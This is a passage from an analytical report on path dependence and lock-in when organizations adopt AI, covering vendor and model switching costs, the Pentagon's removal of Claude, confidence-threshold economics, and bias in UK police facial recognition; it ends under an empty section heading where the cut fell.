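An early choice can also last without any self-reinforcement. Imprinting is the persistence of features that an organization took from its surroundings when it was founded. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed the idea in 1965, after observing that organizations founded in the same period tend to resemble one another for decades. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Schreyögg and Sydow, 2011) explains that an imprinted feature is complete from the start and continues, whereas a path takes shape through later events that nobody can foresee at the beginning. Structural inertia is a more general resistance to change. Organizations develop it because customers and regulators expect them to be reliable, and reliability requires routines. Mature organizations have it whatever they chose early on.

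Suppose that ten years after the benefits office adopted its AI system, its form still has no field for an entry's source. This is imprinting if the designers copied the layout of an old paper form and nobody has reconsidered it since. It is inertia if the office resists changing any form, in which case a different choice in the first week would have been equally hard to alter later. It is path dependence if each new report or program that relied on the form made the next one more likely to rely on it too.

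Whether change gets harder over time should help distinguish these cases. Sydow and colleagues note that without self-reinforcement, switching may be difficult but doesn't become increasingly impossible. Under imprinting, adding the field should take roughly the same effort in the tenth year as in the second, apart from the backlog of old entries, whereas under path dependence it should take far more. The fact that an early choice is still in place isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

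Writing about AI has begun to mix these terms. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that have lasting effects on how AI models behave and how people deploy them. Examples include the choice of training data and the rules developers impose after training, both of which may carry over to successor models. Jedlička uses the phrase when discussing path dependence and lock-in, but most of the examples are closer to imprinting, because a feature passes from one model to the next without being reinforced. Jedlička also writes about developers and whole countries, and offers no evidence about organizations that buy AI systems.

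### Whether a lasting choice is a mistake

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often last but doubt that this does much harm. They use "sensitive dependence on initial conditions" loosely, to cover any early action that puts people on a path they can't leave without cost. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence by how much has gone wrong.

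First-degree path dependence is harmless. An office that arbitrarily picks one of two equally good vendors and stays with it for ten years loses nothing by it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, in which people could have known about a better, feasible option but didn't take it.

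The degree of path dependence can depend on the date. Suppose that adding a source field in the first week would take the benefits office two working days and save one day a month of tracing wrong entries. After three years, adding the field and reconstructing the missing information would take 100 days. This would save only 48 days, because the office plans to replace the whole system in another four years. Leaving the field out is now the right decision, if only staff time counts. Whether it was a mistake in the first week depends on what people knew. The path dependence is second-degree if nobody could have foreseen the monthly day of tracing, and third-degree if a clerk pointed it out and the manager ignored her.

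Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the third degree is rare. People who make seemingly small decisions may well face the full consequences and take them into account. If a better arrangement exists, somebody stands to gain by bringing it about. In Arthur's model, for example, the supplier of the better document reader could sell it below cost until it had enough customers, but the model's assumptions rule that out. If the cost of organizing a switch exceeds the gain, Liebowitz and Margolis don't count staying put as an error. They also reject the two best-known examples of harmful lock-in, disputing that QWERTY is inferior and that Beta was better than VHS.

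This rarity comes partly from the definition, which counts an error as an efficient outcome if the obstacle to correcting it is expensive enough to remove. Still, they reasonably require anyone who claims that an organization is stuck with a bad choice to name a better option and show that it was within reach.

Path-dependence theorists have replied in different ways. Paul David, the economist who made QWERTY famous, later wrote that he had not introduced the idea out of an obsession with inefficiency. This fits poorly with his original 1985 article, which repeated the claim that typists who switch to the Dvorak layout recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Sydow and colleagues keep inefficiency in their theory as a risk, because a locked-in organization may be doing well today but has lost the ability to adopt something better when it needs to. They add that selective perception,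 emotional attachment and internal politics, like calculation, can sustain a pattern. They also cite the political scientist Paul Pierson, who argued that the forces that correct inefficient practices are weaker in political institutions than in markets, because political goals are complex and it is hard to tell which action led to which result.

Pierson's point is the strongest of these replies for public services. The argument that losses prompt people to fix things works best when those who lose can do something about it. A claimant who receives too little because of a misread payslip can't switch to another benefits office, and she may never learn of the error. The clerk who built the form bears none of her loss. Avoidable errors could therefore last much longer in such an office than in the market for video recorders.

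However, Dekker's account of drift mostly concerns second-degree path dependence, because the decisions in it seemed reasonable at the time. If safety margins shrink this way, telling managers to choose more carefully in the first week won't help much, because the information they need doesn't exist yet.

### Path creation

Garud and colleagues object to the idea that chance puts people on a path and only an outside shock can free them. They propose the term "path creation" instead. In their view, people decide which parts of the past to treat as the starting point, and they often set up self-reinforcement on purpose. Sun Microsystems, for example, set several reinforcing mechanisms in motion to promote its programming language Java. Microsoft first ignored Java in public and later embraced it to undermine it.

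On this view, lock-in is only temporary stability. VHS was bound to give way to another recording system eventually, so whether it was ever locked in depends on the period considered. It is also not obvious what counts as an outside shock, since an organization can invite outsiders in. Garud and his co-authors also point out that people who fear a vicious circle can build in checks beforehand. The software company Infosys, for example, set up mechanisms to detect new trends and challenge its entrenched beliefs.

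Sydow and colleagues answer that their theory has always included people's actions. Somebody makes the first choice, others copy it because it works, and even a locked-in pattern would fade if people stopped reproducing it. The range of things people can do shrinks from phase to phase. Changing one's attitude isn't always enough to end a practice, because many practices persist even though the people who live with them find them oppressive. Sydow and colleagues also ask what the word "path" adds if it covers every new development that somebody brings about, whether or not self-reinforcement holds it in place.

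On this last point Sydow and his co-authors seem right, because a theory that calls every innovation a path can't explain why some of them last. But the Infosys example shows that lock-in can depend on preparation. The benefits office could ask an outside team to recheck a random sample of accepted documents every month, starting in the first week. If reviewers later became less attentive, the manager could see it in the sample and wouldn't mistake a fall in reported errors for good news. If the office waited until its fifth year to introduce the check, it would first have to persuade people who had seen nothing wrong for years that they needed it.

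## Choosing the vendor and the model

The benefits office can switch products later, unlike the buyers in Arthur's model. Its document reader has an AI model that interprets the documents and surrounding software that gives the model instructions and passes its answers to the case files. Engineers can often replace the model by changing a single line of code, but how well the office works afterwards depends on what its staff have built around the old model.

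### What builds up around a model

Prompts, the written instructions that accompany each document, gradually become fitted to one model. Suppose the model reads 03/04 on a tenancy agreement as March 4 when the landlord meant April 3. A clerk adds a sentence explaining that the day comes first, and the errors stop. After a year the prompt contains forty such sentences, each correcting an error this model tends to make. Another model will tend to make different errors, so some of the sentences will be useless and a few may cause new errors. The prompts therefore raise the switching cost, meaning everything the office must spend or lose to replace one system with another. They also affect the safety margin, because instructions that prevent errors with the current model can cause errors with its replacement.

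Connectors are code that carries the model's answers into the case files and the payment system. They mostly make switching products more expensive. If a new product labels or orders its answers differently, a programmer has to adapt every connector, but claimants are at risk only if nobody notices a mismatch.

A test set, which is a collection of documents for which the office already knows the right answers, makes it easier to switch models. With a thousand documents, staff can test a replacement in an afternoon. They can also check whether the current model is getting worse. The set is less useful if staff compiled it only from the first model's mistakes, because a new model might get all of those right and fail on documents that the old one read correctly.

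The office may later want the model to do more than read, such as look up a claimant's earlier file and draft a letter. That requires an agent framework, which is software that controls which tools the model can use and when. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), an article on the technology news site VentureBeat, reports that Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, thinks the code wrapped around a model now affects results more than the choice among the leading models does. If he is right, the choice of framework matters both for how hard it is to switch later and for safety, because replacing the framework means rebuilding every workflow that runs on it, and the framework limits how much damage a mistaken model can do.

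Staff habits are easy to overlook because nobody writes them down. Reviewers in the benefits office catch 300 of the 400 misreadings each month, partly because they have learned where this model tends to go wrong. A new model might make only 320 errors a month, but in unfamiliar places, so the reviewers would catch only half. The other 160 would go to the appeals team, which can repair 150, so ten claimants a month would be harmed even though the new model is more accurate. This would continue until the reviewers learned the new model's weak spots.

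Contracts make switching harder by setting minimum terms, and approvals do so because each security review covers one named product. An approval improves the safety margin only if the reviewers examined something that affects errors. It can do harm if the office keeps an outdated model to avoid repeating the paperwork.

Writing its own software wouldn't free the office from dependence on outside suppliers. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that companies that build applications with AI coding tools own the code but come to depend on outside AI suppliers. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how costly that dependence is.

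### What happens when companies swap models

In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system (one in everyday use) within the past 12 months while keeping the surrounding application. Among these, 70% said the switch required at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model, and 36% said this extra work took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

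For 55% of those whose companies had swapped models, the new model performed at least as well as the old one. The companies of the other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model. Marshall gives one figure for both outcomes, which is unfortunate because they have different implications for safety. A company that goes back has noticed the problem and still has a working system to return to, but it can't do this once the supplier has retired the old model.

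These percentages are rough. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 162 companies named a primary agent platform in the August survey of the same series. If the October sample was about as large, about 76 respondents had experienced a swap, and the 70% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points even if the sample were random. The samples probably aren't random, since VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes the respondents to its June surveys as self-selected.

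The question also seems to cover upgrades to the same supplier's next model, which should usually be easier than a move to a competitor. The 47% excludes companies that wanted to swap but found it too hard. Respondents judged performance themselves, so the results can't show whether more harmful errors got through after a swap. VentureBeat didn't ask which parts of the application needed rework, so the results also can't show how much of the effort came from prompts.

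A survey by the software company Zapier seems to give a bleaker picture. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) covers 542 US executives and decision-makers whose organizations pay for AI. Of these, 89% believed they could switch vendors within four weeks. Two-thirds had already tried to migrate, but only 42% of those described the move as smooth. For the rest, it failed or took significantly more effort than expected. Zapier presents this gap as evidence of overconfidence, but it is itself a vendor, selling software that connects applications to several AI suppliers.

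The numbers don't quite support that reading. If 89% were confident and 66% had tried, at least 55% must be in both groups. So at least five in six of those who had been through a migration still thought they could switch within a month. A move can be harder than expected and still take less than four weeks. The more worrying figures for safety are that 27% said they relied on their AI vendors for most or all of their operations, and another 47% said at least one key function would stop working correctly if their main vendor's services ended tomorrow.

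### Whether models are easier to leave than older software

Some people in the industry think that depending on the layers around a model is more dangerous than depending on the model itself, and that companies worry about the wrong one. Messer, an entrepreneur who runs AI businesses, argues in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026) that the best open and closed models are now nearly interchangeable. Messer compares the layers around them with Oracle's database software. The standard query language SQL worked on any database, but Oracle also offered its own extension, PL/SQL, and customers spent decades writing business rules in it. When they wanted to leave, they had to rewrite all that code. VentureBeat's *Claude's next enterprise battle is not models, it's the agent control plane* also argues that a model is easier to swap than the software in which agents run.

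The October survey supports part of this. Almost half the respondents reported a swap within a year, and for most of them the work took weeks, which is little compared with rewriting decades of code. But the survey contradicts the stronger idea that models are interchangeable parts, because only 13% of the swaps were nearly effortless and 45% ended in rework or a return to the old model. Messer also cites a rise from 68% to 81% in the share of enterprises that run three or more model families, but a company can run each model in a separate application and still find it hard to replace any of them.

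The survey can't test the claim about the surrounding layers, because VentureBeat asked only about swaps that left the application in place. 商傳媒's *企業換AI供應商落差大 僅四成順利轉移引發綁架警訊* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a report by the trade publication TechTarget, presents the opposite view. It describes leaving ordinary cloud software as often little more than a data export, and leaving an AI vendor as much harder because of prompt libraries, development kits, agent frameworks and staff habits. The two sides are partly comparing different things. Replacing an AI model is harder than exporting a customer list but easier than replacing a database with twenty years of business rules in it.

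A more important difference for lock-in is that AI models are replaced more often than older software. A company could keep an Oracle database for decades, but a better model arrives every few months and suppliers retire old ones, so customers have to get used to switching. PayPal has changed the model in one application or another "many times", according to Ren Zhang, its head of AI product. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own examples, has to be redone for each new model, and PayPal later decided to do less of it partly for that reason. The work involved in switching led PayPal to make later switches easier, which is a loop gain below 1, the reverse of what happens in Arthur's market.

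One company's experience doesn't show how common this is. To find out, researchers could survey companies about how old each system was when its model changed and how long the change took. If changes took much longer in three-year-old systems than in new ones, that would point to path dependence.

### The removal of Claude from the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense is the best-documented case of an organization that had to stop using a model by a deadline. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its Claude became the first model the military approved for classified networks. The two sides then disagreed because Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the formal designation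 followed in early March. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because military platforms already relied on them.

Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), but the deadline moved twice. A March 6 memo allowed 180 days, until September 2, and an almost identical memo on April 2 restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. Units could ask to keep Claude for longer, but only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

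Forecasts of the effort varied widely. MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, expected little disruption. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, the head of a contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

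Saunders's interview appears in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report that also describes what users lost in the first weeks. Some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers lost a widely used coding tool and faced losing the agents they had made to sift data. The software company Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and targeting, because it contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude's coding tool. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, the same distinction as in the reviewer example above.

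Some staff delayed the change on purpose. One federal agency's chief information officer was betting on a settlement. Others were still using Claude to create automated workflows, so some parts of the department kept growing more dependent on Claude after the order to remove it.

In September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". He also told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report that relays the BBC, states that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early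 October. That was about seven months after Hegseth's announcement and more than a month after the original deadline. The report attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

The switch was costly, but the Pentagon wasn't locked in to Claude, even though Claude was at first the only model on the classified networks and some users considered it the best available. The Pentagon had advantages that a benefits office lacks, including a very large budget, several rival suppliers eager for its business and some control over its own certification process. The effect on safety is much less clear. The complaints came mostly from anonymous users in March, and the favorable reports came from the official in charge of the move. Neither the users nor the official compared error rates before and after the switch, which would be the most important measure for a targeting system.

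Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. An official who complained about losing Claude's coding tool agreed that developers shouldn't depend on one product. In March, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) had described the shock among defence leaders when they realized how indispensable Anthropic had become.

### Terms to settle before signing

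An office can negotiate best before it has built anything around a product. Klotz summarizes the economic argument, which goes back to Oliver Williamson, that whoever makes investments useful only with one partner gives that partner the power to demand worse terms later. The office can negotiate again at renewal, but by then it has forty sentences in its prompt and reviewers who know how one model behaves. Several terms that affect the safety margin are therefore early integration choices.

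One is access to logs that record each document, the model's answer and the model version. Suppose an update causes the model to misread a new type of payslip for six weeks before anyone notices. The office can use the logs to list and recheck the payslips the new version handled. Otherwise, it has to go through all 15,000 documents from that period or wait for claimants to complain.

The office also needs the right to pin a version, which means keeping one fixed version of the model until the office decides to change. Otherwise the supplier can replace the model overnight, and the confidence scores and the 4% error rate that staff measured in the first month may no longer be accurate.

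Pinning a model version works only until the supplier retires it, so the notice period matters too. In the VentureBeat survey, more than a third of swaps took over a month, and many ended in rework or a return to the old model. If a contract guarantees 60 days' notice and an office needs 40 to adapt its prompts and connectors, it would have 20 days to find out whether the reviewers can still catch enough errors before it loses the option of going back.

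A fallback supplier protects the office against sudden interruptions if staff have already tested its product on the office's own documents. In mid-June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off all customers worldwide from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. The suspension lasted almost three weeks. *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) recounts the episode and includes a warning about dependence from Michael Pelosi, who works for the rival company Cohere. Pelosi has a commercial interest in that warning, but no customer could have prevented the suspension by using the models more carefully.

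A second supplier doesn't help if its product runs on the same model, and the office may not know whether it does. When the Pentagon ordered its contractors to report their use of Anthropic's products, many faced a difficult inventory, because software companies build on one another's services and the end user often can't see which model a product uses. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors just over three weeks to find out. A benefits office could ask which model a product runs on before buying it.

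Shared models can also fail without going offline. If every benefits office in a region uses the same model, they will all misread a new payslip format in the same week. An office that compares its results with its neighbours' will find nothing unusual, and an appeals body that serves them all will receive the errors at once. No office can measure this risk from its own records, however good they are.

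### What the EU Data Act covers

European law sets some of the exit terms. Since September 12, 2025, the EU Data Act has given cloud customers the right to move to another provider or to their own equipment. The contract may not require more than two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer. If that isn't technically feasible, the provider must explain why and can take up to seven months. Customers get at least another 30 days to retrieve their data. Providers may charge no more than their own costs for the switch, and from January 12, 2027 they may not charge for it.

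The switching rules cover AI only when it is supplied as a "data processing service", which the Act defines as on-demand network access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. A document reader that runs in the vendor's cloud very probably qualifies, as does a model that customers reach through a supplier's online service, although the definition leaves some room for dispute. A model that the office runs on its own machines falls outside the definition. Services that a provider has largely custom-built for one customer are exempt from several of the duties.

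Where the Act applies, the office can take its data with it, including what it sent to the service and what it got back, which should cover its prompts and the model's past answers. This right excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, so the office probably couldn't take a fine-tuned model. Providers of basic computing infrastructure must also help customers achieve comparable results with the new service. Providers of finished software don't have that duty, but they must offer open interfaces and export the data in a machine-readable format.

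The Act therefore makes it cheaper to leave but doesn't reduce the weeks of rework that most respondents described to VentureBeat. Its switching rules also don't specify how long a supplier must keep an old model running or how much warning it must give. The experts 商傳媒 cites recommend writing the notice period and the procedures for returning data and handing over work into the purchase contract, then rehearsing the exit regularly with different applications. The benefits office could rehearse by sending a few hundred documents to the second supplier each quarter and having the usual reviewers check the results.

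## Setting the confidence threshold

Whichever product the benefits office buys, somebody has to set the confidence threshold. The document reader gives every document a score between 0 and 1, and documents that score below the threshold go to reviewers. If a reviewer checks a document that the AI read correctly, that is a false alarm. A miss is a misreading that gets through, usually because the document scored above the threshold and nobody checked it. A higher threshold means more false alarms and fewer misses.

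### Weighing false alarms against misses

Suppose a needless check costs $2 of a clerk's time and a miss costs $18 in late rent, phone calls and corrections. Let p be the probability that the AI misread a particular document. Checking it wastes $2 with probability 1 − p, and skipping it loses $18 with probability p. Checking is therefore cheaper when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

which is the same as saying that p is greater than

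t* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

For this office, t* is 2/20, or 0.1. If a document has a 5% chance of being wrong, checking it costs $1.90 on average and skipping it costs 90 cents. At a 20% chance, checking costs $1.60 and skipping costs $3.60. The office should therefore check every document with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the product's score is the probability that it read the document correctly, the confidence threshold is 0.9.

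Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so any office where a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm should set its threshold at 0.1. Classification software commonly defaults to 0.5, which is right only when both mistakes cost the same. With that default, the benefits office would accept a document with a 40% chance of being wrong, which on average would save $1.20 in checking and lose $7.20 through errors.

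The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error in the documents they check. If they catch only 80%, a check is worth less and t* rises to 2/(2 + 0.8 × 18), or about 0.12. Applying the higher threshold would mean checking fewer documents, but an office whose reviewers miss a fifth of the errors would do better to find out why.

The formula also requires a calibrated score, meaning, for example, that nine in ten documents scoring 0.9 are correct. If the formula gives a threshold of 0.9 but a tenth of the documents scoring 0.97 are wrong, the right threshold is 0.97, and an office that used 0.9 would accept far too many documents. Staff can check calibration by sorting a test set by score and counting the errors in each band. A product with badly calibrated scores is still useful if it ranks documents well, but the office then has to choose the threshold from its own counts.

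The cost of a miss is harder to estimate than anything above. The office pays for the checks, but the claimant bears most of the cost of a misreading. If the office counted only its own expenses, say $5 for a corrected letter, t* would be 2/7, and it would accept documents with up to a 29% chance of being wrong.

### Offices A and B

Two benefits offices, A and B, each receive 10,000 documents a month and use the same product, which misreads 400 of them. Office A reviews the 20% of outputs with the lowest confidence, which contain 60% of the errors. Office B reviews the lowest 10%, which contain 40%. Reviewers in both offices catch 80% of the errors they see.

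| Each month | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents reviewed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 240 | 160 |
| Errors caught | 192 | 128 |
| Errors missed | 208 | 272 |

Office B misses 64 more errors a month than Office A, about 31% more. The difference in harm could be larger. If each office has an appeals team that can correct 150 errors a month, A leaves 58 claimants with an uncorrected mistake and B leaves 122.

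Yet B's threshold may still be reasonable. The extra 1,000 documents that A reviews contain 80 errors, of which the reviewers catch 64, and the other 920 checks are false alarms. At the prices above, A spends $1,840 to prevent $1,152 of harm. Its stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than $28.75, or about 14 times as much as a false alarm. A missed rent payment probably costs a claimant that much, so A is probably right, but two sensible managers could easily disagree about it in the first week.

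The offices' records would mislead anyone who tried to settle the matter later. A's reviewers log 192 errors a month and B's log 128, so B's AI appears more accurate.

### Why a threshold stays where it is

B hired enough reviewers for 1,000 documents a month, and A's stricter threshold would double their work, so a manager who proposed it would have to ask for more money. If B has also promised its ministry that staff will handle no more than 10% of documents, adopting the threshold would break that promise.

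She would also have little evidence to support her request. Each month, 240 errors score above B's threshold, and the office learns of an error only if a claimant notices it. Rechecking a random 300 of the 9,000 accepted documents would find about eight errors a month, enough to show that the problem exists.

Loosening a threshold is easier than tightening it because it saves time immediately, and the resulting harm falls on people scattered across the caseload. Tightening takes more time immediately, and its benefit is that some harm doesn't happen. B is therefore more likely to loosen its threshold, which would widen the gap with A, than to adopt A's stricter one.

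### The British police database

British police forces raised the threshold for their facial recognition searches in 2024 and soon lowered it again. The searches compare images from sources such as CCTV and phones with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The software, from the German company Cognitec, scores how similar two faces are and returns those above the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore gives staff fewer results to check, whereas in the benefits office it gives them more. A false alarm is a stranger's face in the results, and a miss is a suspect who is in the database but doesn't appear in the results.

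In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that National Physical Laboratory tests had found a bias in their facial recognition system, which was more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher confidence threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. Wilding and Boffey revealed these events in December 2025 in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the council.

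The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) shows what each setting does. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, mostly custody photographs. The collection contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and none in another 3,914. In the second group, any face the software returned was a false match.

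| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But according to the Home Office's summary, the software at the police's setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

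Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 affects groups very differently. For white women, correct matches rise by 6.5 percentage points and false matches by only 0.1, while for Black women, correct matches rise by 9.3 points and false matches by 9.9. Because the same score carries a much higher risk of error for one group than for another, a single threshold can't give the same balance between correct and false matches for everyone. Raising it to 0.90 removes the false matches, but the software then finds 98% of Asian volunteers and only 87% of Black volunteers.

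Real searches probably produce more false matches than the table suggests. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, whereas CCTV stills are often blurred. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection, so it contains more strangers who resemble any given suspect.

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, counts 252,798 searches of this kind in 2024, or about 21,000 a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would have removed possible matches from nearly 9,000 searches a month. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. The fall in practice may have been much larger because poor images score low even when the match is right, in which case the police lost many real suspects. Another possible explanation is that a large share of the lost matches were wrong. The number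 of leads isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so someone would have to follow up a sample of the lost matches.

The council restored the old setting within about a month, so nothing technical held the threshold in place. Forces had grown used to a system that returned a face in more than half of searches, and they described the stricter version as "a once effective tactic" that was no longer much use. If they had started with a system that returned a face in 14% of searches, they might have been content with it. Or detectives may simply want as many leads as they can get, and would have complained whatever they were used to. This one case fits both explanations, but the early setting is important only in the first.

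#### What has happened since

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, disclosed in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 5, 2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after the police chiefs did.

According to the documents Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. On January 8, 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary committed 100 miles from where he was at the time. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* attributes the arrest to a false match and reports that he is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police. The force wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.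 It denied racial profiling, saying officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest. Choudhury, who has a beard, thought the clean-shaven suspect looked about ten years younger than him.

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament in March, the minister Jones (2026) said that one chief constable sets the confidence threshold for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. Jones also confirmed a £26 million commitment to a national system with a new algorithm, which the police had yet to test in operation.

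The police inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's coverage of them. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one without making enough further enquiries. These failures matter because the case for a low threshold depends on people filtering out the false matches.

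CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, attributes two more figures to the inspectors. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. It is unclear whether the 74% was calculated in the same way as the earlier 56%. If so, searches now return a possible match even more often than before the brief tightening.

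The government plans to legislate, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on November 4, promises a new independent body that can enforce standards, along with specific powers and duties for organizations that use the technology. A regulator with access to the tests could at least ask why a threshold had gone down again.

### When the same number changes meaning

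The police can't reuse their old threshold with the new Idemia algorithm, which gives scores in the thousands. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the software identified every volunteer and returned no false matches at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. At 2,010, 5% of searches for people outside the collection returned a false match, and differences between age groups appeared. At 7,727, the software missed 5% of the people it should have found. The Home Office's assurance that the new algorithm can run without significant bias therefore depends on someone choosing the right threshold and on real images producing similar results to the test images.

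Police forces that scan live crowds already use different scales. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* gives a threshold of 0.64 for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police and 55 for Essex Police, numbers too far apart to be confused. South Wales Police also allows a lower threshold only "with a full rationale" in the application, which is a simple way to make lowering the threshold at least as much trouble as raising it.

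An update that keeps the old scale is more dangerous. Suppose office B's supplier releases a version that makes just as many errors but gives slightly higher scores. Now 6% of documents, or 600 a month, score below 0.9, down from 10%. If those documents contain 30% of the errors, reviewers see 120 errors and catch 96. The office misses 304 errors a month, up from 272, although nobody has changed the threshold. The reviewers are unlikely to complain, because they have less work. B could notice the change by tracking the share of documents below the threshold every week, and correct for it by rerunning the test set and choosing a new threshold.

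Keeping the old version avoids this problem but also preserves the old version's faults. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police database ran version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. Replacing the software also requires an organization to choose a threshold again, which gives it a chance to correct a poor one, though the people choosing will remember how many results the old system gave them.

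### Two defaults from the past

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, to compare all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The ACLU left the confidence threshold at the default of 80%, and the software matched 28 members to photographs of other people. Amazon replied that 80% suited everyday uses such as recognizing celebrities, but that police should use a much higher threshold, which it soon specified as 99%. When Amazon repeated the test at 99% with a larger collection of photographs, it reported no false matches.

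Both sides had a point. The ACLU's test didn't follow Amazon's advice to the police, but customers who don't choose a threshold get the default. A sheriff's office in Oregon, one of the service's best-known police customers, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it didn't set a confidence threshold. The percentage was also easy to misread. It measured how similar two faces were, so 80% didn't mean an 80% chance that they belonged to the same person. Amazon suspended police use of the service in 2020 and later extended the suspension indefinitely.

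The threshold mattered less for the Epic Sepsis Model because its scores predicted sepsis poorly. The model came with Epic's patient record software and estimated which hospital patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, using an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

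A lower threshold would have caught more cases but sent doctors to even more patients without sepsis, while a higher one would have done the reverse. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the sick patient higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%. A hospital could have adjusted the threshold for months without solving its problem, and would have learned this only by checking the model against its own patients. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so the Michigan results describe an older version.

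### Defaults that are cheap to reverse

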